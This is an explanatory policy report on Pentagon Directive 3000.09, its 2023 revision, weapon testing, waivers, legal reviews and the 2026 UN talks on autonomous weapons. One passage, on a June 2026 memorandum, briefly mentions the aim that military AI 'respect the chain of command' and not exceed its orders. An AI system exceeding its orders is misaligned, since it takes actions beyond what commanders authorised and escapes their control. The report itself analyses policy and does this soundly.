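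There is a good case for updating mission software quickly. In Ukraine, a drone can become useless when the enemy changes its jamming, so an army that takes years to approve new software will send soldiers to war with old software. Slow procedures don't guarantee safety either, since the US Army went to war in 2003 with a known fault in Patriot's software. Developers working beside a unit might have learned of such a fault and corrected it within weeks.

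But competitions are better at revealing a weak weapon than a rare and terrible mistake. Mission software that attacks a friendly aircraft once in 2,000 engagements would probably get through a contest of 200 engagements without attacking one, and could be on hundreds of aircraft before anyone noticed the fault. Frequent updates make such faults harder to catch, because testers would have to check every version for new ones.

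A proposal in the Senate would give a similar command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. This could speed up testing, since the same commander would control the aircraft, the crews and the schedule. But that commander, under orders to field the weapons quickly, would also judge them before they reached the senior review that Pentagon policy requires for some autonomous weapons.

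## The Pentagon directive and the United Nations talks: rules on human judgement

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires some autonomous weapons to pass a senior review. The latest public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which had a different rule for drones that lose their link. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and it does not bind other countries.

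International rules would need a treaty, which governments have discussed in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, but did not agree that it would be legally binding.

### Human judgement without a human in the loop

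The Pentagon directive's central rule is that designers must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people believe that American policy also requires a "human in the loop", a person who approves every attack, but the directive has no such requirement and never uses the phrase. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out that the revised policy still did not forbid the military to develop or deploy "killer robots".

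The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement does not have to mean manual control. A commander can therefore exercise it in advance, by choosing the area, the time and the type of radar to attack, and then send a weapon that nobody supervises. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the phrase survived the revision unchanged and has been central to the American position at the UN. He led the group that drafted the 2012 version and now works at CNAS, a Washington think tank.

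The directive also requires training and controls that trained operators can readily follow, because a commander can't exercise judgement about a weapon she doesn't understand. The 2023 version added that the controls should make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably not have met this requirement, since an order to ready the launchers also let the software fire.

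The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) similarly describes Lavender and The Gospel as aids to targeting and warns against automatically confusing them with autonomous weapons. The Israeli army reportedly used both systems to identify suspected targets in Gaza.

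That line is legally clear, but it can fail to show where human judgement is weakest. An officer who approves 100 buildings recommended as targets in an hour has little time to judge any of them. A commander who spends a day planning one flight of an autonomous Harpy drone over the sea may exercise far more judgement, although she never sees the radar it attacks.

### How the directive defines selecting a target

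The directive counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, so adding a stop button does not make the weapon semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The 2012 version did not define a "specific target group", and Scharre says this caused considerable confusion. The 2023 version explains that a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank does not. A drone would therefore remain semi-autonomous if its pilot selected a convoy of five military trucks and let it hit any of them, but it would be autonomous if the pilot told it to hit any truck of the same model in the district.

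Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. The same missile may therefore fit the definition when fired over an empty desert but fit it less clearly over a busy road, where the seeker could detect other vehicles.

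Suppose an area has two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, scattered at random. If the seeker switches on over a tenth of a square kilometre, there is an 18% chance that at least one is in view. If it switches on over a square kilometre, the chance is 86%. The crew might have done its best in both cases, and the directive gives no figure above which the weapon counts as autonomous.

The same uncertainty affects a drone that loses sight of its target truck behind trees and searches for it again. The drone is semi-autonomous if its designers intended it to engage only the original truck, even if it sometimes selects a similar one instead. Intention is a reasonable way to classify a weapon before anyone has used it, but the people in the other truck are at risk whatever the designers intended.

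### Two drones that lose their link

Suppose jamming cuts the links to two attack drones. One keeps following the military truck its pilot selected. The other starts searching a 10-by-10-kilometre area for any military truck.

| | Keeps the chosen truck | Searches for a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Senior review | Not required | Required before development and again before fielding |
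| Testing and legal review | Required | Required |
| May it attack after losing the link? | Yes, within the commander's limits | Yes, if officials have approved the weapon and it stays within the limits |
| If it can't stay within the limits | It must end the attack, since it can't ask the operator | The same |

The 2012 directive dealt with this situation explicitly. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon would not select and engage new targets if its link failed or degraded. A drone could finish an attack on the chosen truck but could not look for another.

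The 2023 version omits that sentence, although people sometimes still cite it as current policy. The change matters less than it seems because both versions require senior approval for a drone designed to start searching when its link fails. Under the 2012 rules, such a drone broke the requirement and lost its exemption from approval. Under the 2023 rules, it needs approval because it has an autonomous mode, even if commanders plan never to use that mode.

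The old sentence was easier to test, because a tester could cut the link and see whether the drone picked a new target. The 2023 version is broader. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But they need only reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

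### Limits on time and area

Under the Pentagon directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. The 2012 version limited only the time. According to Scharre, the added limit on area means that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

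However, the directive sets no maximum time or area for a search. A commander who intends a drone to search a valley for 30 minutes complies, and so might one who intends it to search a province for a week. Engineers can enforce either limit with a clock and a navigation system, but the longer search would pass many more civilian vehicles. Reviewers therefore have to ask whether the commander's intention was sensible as well as whether the drone will respect it.

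### Testing and protection against intruders

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, with "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The 2012 version required measures that would "ensure" this. Scharre calls the new wording softer, but it is also more accurate, because no test can rule out every mistake.

Under the directive, an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a number in the directive itself, what counts as "sufficient" depends on who is judging. An official worried about hitting friendly aircraft could read the same test results differently from one worried about an approaching deadline.

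New software must go through further testing, as directed by the Pentagon's testing office, to check that critical safety features still work. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. These two requirements conflict if developers change the software every fortnight.

The directive also requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference might cause. The 2012 version referred to "loss of control" to unauthorised parties, while the 2023 version refers to such parties "interfering" with the weapon. The newer wording fits more cases, such as an intruder changing a drone's target list before launch.

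### Senior review and the weapons that avoid it

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon normally needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A working group advises the officials.

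At the development stage, the reviewers check whether the design allows human judgement, keeps the weapon within limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for test results, adequate training, a way to monitor the weapon in use, and evidence that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly.

A changed weapon can require a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. If they approved a drone to attack tanks in open country, adding vans to its target list or sending it over a city would surely qualify. Retraining its recognition software on another month of pictures might not. Small changes could eventually add up to a different weapon, but the directive requires a comparison with the approved scope, not just with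 last month's version, so someone has to keep making that comparison.

The directive's definition of "fielding" also includes prototypes in operational use, but not tests, exercises or experiments. This could matter for Project Agincourt, whose leaders want to choose weapons partly by their results in exercises and combat. A new autonomous drone could take part in an exercise without approval for fielding, but using it in combat would be operational use.

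Several kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or ships, again only against equipment;
- systems such as jammers that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

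The exemption for defending bases makes sense for a missile battery, which may have only seconds to respond. But it also appears to cover Patriot's automatic mode, which destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003. Limiting automatic fire to equipment does not prevent deaths, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. An exempt weapon still needs ordinary testing and a legal review.

Scharre points out that the 2023 version widened these exemptions. Under the 2012 rules, a supervised weapon had to be at the base or on the crewed platform it defended, so people nearby could shut it down by hand. The 2023 rules allow the weapon to be elsewhere on the network or on an uncrewed ship. Jamming could then cut off the supervisor while the weapon kept firing, and the weapon would still count as "operator-supervised" because the definition depends on how it was designed.

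### Waivers and legal review

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". Scharre notes that the 2012 version appeared to require three officials to request a waiver together, while now any one of four can request it. One official could therefore obtain a waiver for a drone without the agreement of a colleague who thought it too risky. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

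A waiver exempts a weapon only from the review. The weapon must still allow appropriate human judgement and go through testing. The 2012 version explicitly barred waivers of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause does not, but another part of the directive still requires lawyers to review any weapon the military intends to acquire or modify.

Legal reviews of weapons long predate AI. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but carries out similar reviews under its own rules. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target.

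The third question is hard to answer for a drone that searches for targets because the answer depends on where people send it. A drone that mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military trucks may be lawful over an empty firing range but unlawful over a town. The reviewer can approve the drone for stated uses, but another lawyer must then assess each mission. Both need error rates measured in conditions like those the drone will face, and the law of war doesn't set a maximum acceptable rate.

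The Pentagon also wants some of these reviews done faster. A memorandum on counter-drone weapons generally gives lawyers 10 days to complete a review once they have the necessary information, according to a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memorandum also requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to record their reasons for denying a request to use such a weapon.

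Ten days may be enough for a net or a jammer, or for a system that resembles one already reviewed. It would be short for a new interceptor that picks its own targets near an airport, because lawyers would need to know how often it mistakes a light aircraft for a drone. If officials have to justify only their refusals, they have a reason to approve doubtful cases. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise on safety.

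### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 includes an assurance clause that limits suppliers' power over military AI. The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to its rules. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing the changes.

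The memorandum gives only a general idea of what the update should do. The White House wants the Pentagon to review the directive every year, and AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the aim of adopting AI that will "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That aim deals with AI that exceeds its orders, but it helps little when a drone follows its orders and mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one.

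Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week later, concerned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the danger if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. The question is sensible because a revision could keep the phrase about human judgement but weaken the tests that make it meaningful.

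Some changes would clarify the directive without causing delays. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. An update could state when a drone that has lost sight of its target may attack again, restore the 2012 rule on lost communications links, and set an expiry date for waivers.

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit. He said people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Like the directive's standard, his is based on well-founded trust in the weapon rather than a person's approval of each target. Whether that trust is well founded depends on the testing, which Gallego feared an update might shorten.

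Congress could make some rules harder to change by putting them into law, since the Pentagon could not then drop them by revising its own directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress would still have to decide whether "authority" means approving each target or only ordering the mission.

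### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The organisation is part of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty requiring "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group named after the rule on weapon reviews, introduced that term in 2013, a few months after the first version of the directive. The group wanted governments to agree that people must control individual attacks and then work out what such control requires.

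People have since used the term to mean different things. Some mean that a person must approve each target, and others that a person must be able to stop the attack. A third group requires only that people understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will hit. Some existing weapons meet one of these standards but not another.

| Weapon | Did a person approve the target? | Can anyone stop the attack? | Can people foresee what it will hit? |
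|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell fired at a truck that a scout can see | Yes | No | Usually |
| Drone locked onto a truck, with its link jammed | Yes | No | Usually |
| Patriot in automatic mode | No | Yes, briefly | In a heavy missile attack, but not reliably over Iraq in 2003 |
| Harpy searching for radars over the sea | No | No | Usually |
| Drone searching a town for military trucks | No | No | No |

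A rule that someone must always be able to stop an attack would ban ordinary artillery, which nobody in Geneva proposes. A rule that someone must approve each target would ban the Harpy and automatic missile defence, but would let an officer approve a long list of targets without properly checking them. Foreseeability separates the weapons more sensibly, but it is the hardest standard to verify because it depends on what a weapon's users knew and where they used it.

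The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding version in 2018. They require that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. A searching drone that recognises trucks but not a surrendering driver would fail the first condition, because the surrender is a decisive reason to hold fire. It could also fail the second if the designer understood only the software and the commander understood only the mission.

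### Is the term too vague to be law?

Critics object that engineers can't build to a standard of "meaningful" control and that commanders can't know in advance whether they have met it. Two governments could sign the same treaty and field very different weapons. A government could also claim that its own weapons are under meaningful control and its enemy's are not.

The law of war already relies on terms of this kind. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the military advantage. Neither word has a numerical threshold, but military manuals, trials and decades of argument have given both some meaning. The United States is also in a weak position to object to vagueness, because its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise.

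The comparison is limited because courts and commanders could use real cases to work out what "excessive" means, while there are few public cases involving autonomous weapons, and the facts of those are often disputed. Governments also disagree about the rule's purpose, not only its borderline cases. If a treaty contained only the term, each government would probably read it as permitting the weapons it already had.

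The objection is much weaker if the term is the heading for specific duties. A treaty could limit the kinds of object a weapon may select, the size of the area, the length of the search and the number of attacks. An engineer can build to those limits, and an investigator can check some of them afterwards. If a drone searched for 40 minutes when the approved limit was 30, that could breach the treaty regardless of how anyone interpreted "meaningful".

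### Would "human command" be better?

Another proposal is to use the term "human command". Command is the authority to give orders and the responsibility for them, and armed forces already have rules about who holds it. The term also avoids suggesting that someone must steer the weapon throughout its flight. A commander remains in command of a submarine that can't receive messages, and could also remain in command of a drone after jamming cuts its link.

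A chain of command works well against the danger of weapons being used without orders. A unit that launches a drone without its commanders' authorisation has clearly broken the chain. Command also gives investigators a person to question. Governments in the Geneva talks recognised its importance in 2019, when they agreed on principles that refer to operating weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

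But almost any weapon launched on orders is under human command. A general could order a thousand drones to search a city for a month, and the chain of command would be intact while the drones attacked anything their software classified as a truck. The standard would therefore allow the weapons that worry supporters of a treaty most.

A soldier ordered to destroy trucks in a valley can also notice that one is now being used as an ambulance, and ask for new orders or refuse to fire. Software can do this only if its developers have designed it to recognise the situation. A commander therefore has to anticipate more exceptions when using software than when commanding a platoon.

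A treaty would need to require both command and control, since responsibility alone doesn't prevent a mistake. If it required only command, victims might at least know whom to blame. But a commander could argue that he had no way to foresee or stop the attack, and courts may then hesitate to convict him.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has a proposal that depends less on the meaning of one phrase. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), it wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, the suggested restrictions included:

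- targeting only objects that are military by nature;
- limiting the time, the area and the scale of use;
- using the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- making sure that people can supervise the weapon, step in and switch it off in time.

These rules would probably not cover a jammed drone that stays on the truck its pilot chose, because a person selected the target. The searching drone would not meet the rules in an area with 200 civilian vehicles, and nobody could supervise it without its link. Under the Pentagon's directive, the same drone could go into service if the three officials approved it.

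The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets. It only excludes them from the exemptions, so they need senior review. One practical argument for a complete ban is that software can recognise a tank much more easily than it can tell a soldier from a civilian, or a fighting soldier from a wounded one. The UN human rights office also warns that, without a ban, such weapons could become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain (The News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A treaty could reduce that risk by limiting production and exports, but it could not prevent a group from adding a cheap computer to a commercial drone.

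Opponents of a ban argue that autonomy can also spare civilians, and the United States has made this case at the talks. The argument is persuasive for some weapons. A drone that tracks one truck until it hits it may kill fewer bystanders than a dozen shells fired at the same road. The argument applies less easily to drones that search for people, because they gain little precision if they can't tell whom they are allowed to attack.

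Armies that defend towns would find the restriction to places without civilians the hardest part of the proposal to accept. An automatic battery that protects a city from missiles has to operate among civilians, and switching it off would endanger them. A treaty could make an exception for supervised defence against incoming munitions, but negotiators would then have to stop the exception from growing, as the Pentagon's grew to include weapons on uncrewed ships.

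### Which governments want a treaty

More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, according to LB.ua, which relayed reports by the Guardian and AP. Russia obstructed tighter limits, and the United States did not support legally binding rules. Lex International, an organisation cited in news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, also lists India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway among the states pushing for them.

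Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol, although its former defence minister has said that its forces were testing drones that choose their own targets. These positions can be consistent, because a country may need a weapon while its enemy has it and still prefer that neither had it. Ukraine would also have good reason to doubt that Russia would keep to a treaty.

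In 2018 China expressed support for banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its proposed definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once started and that could learn and expand their abilities beyond human expectations. A drone with a recall command would not meet that definition, even if it chose all its targets itself. A treaty that used this definition might prohibit almost none of the weapons that armies are buying.

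The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal that most members support. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) criticised some states for using the rule to block progress. However, the rule keeps the main military powers, which are building the most advanced autonomous weapons, in the talks.

### The September text and the November conference

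A group of government experts met twice in 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report sets out elements for an instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch foreign minister wrote that 128 states had reached agreement. According to news.at, the report defines lethal autonomous weapons, a point governments had long disagreed on. The report was not published at first. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of wanting to weaken it.

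Drafts from 2025 described a weapon that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks, which is close to the Pentagon's definition. They also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the American wording with the one the campaigners prefer. Both sides could accept the phrase partly because each could keep its own reading of it.

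The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. After talks that continued overnight into 21 November, the conference agreed on a weaker mandate, under which the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

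Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity.

The mandate is progress for a forum that had spent more than a decade on discussion, because the experts now have to write an instrument. But the conference postponed the decision on the instrument's legal force, which was the main point in dispute. The mandate leaves the states that opposed a binding treaty in November just as able to oppose one when the experts report.

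Supporters could instead negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument. Governments also went outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

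A treaty that the main military powers did not join could still affect them. It might discourage companies in member states from selling them components and make their allies reluctant to host the weapons. Compliance would be harder to check than with a ban on mines. A drone that follows a truck chosen by a person and one that searches for its own target may have the same camera, computer and explosive, so an inspector would have to examine the software, which the owner could replace after the inspection. Rules on use would be easier to enforce if armies had to keep records of the area, time limit and target list loaded before each flight.

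Development of the weapons is also outpacing the talks. The experts' mandate runs until 2028, while the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operations in October 2027. In 2026, Ukrainians were already finding a new Russian autonomous device every two or three weeks. At that rate, they would find 35 to 52 more before the experts have to report.
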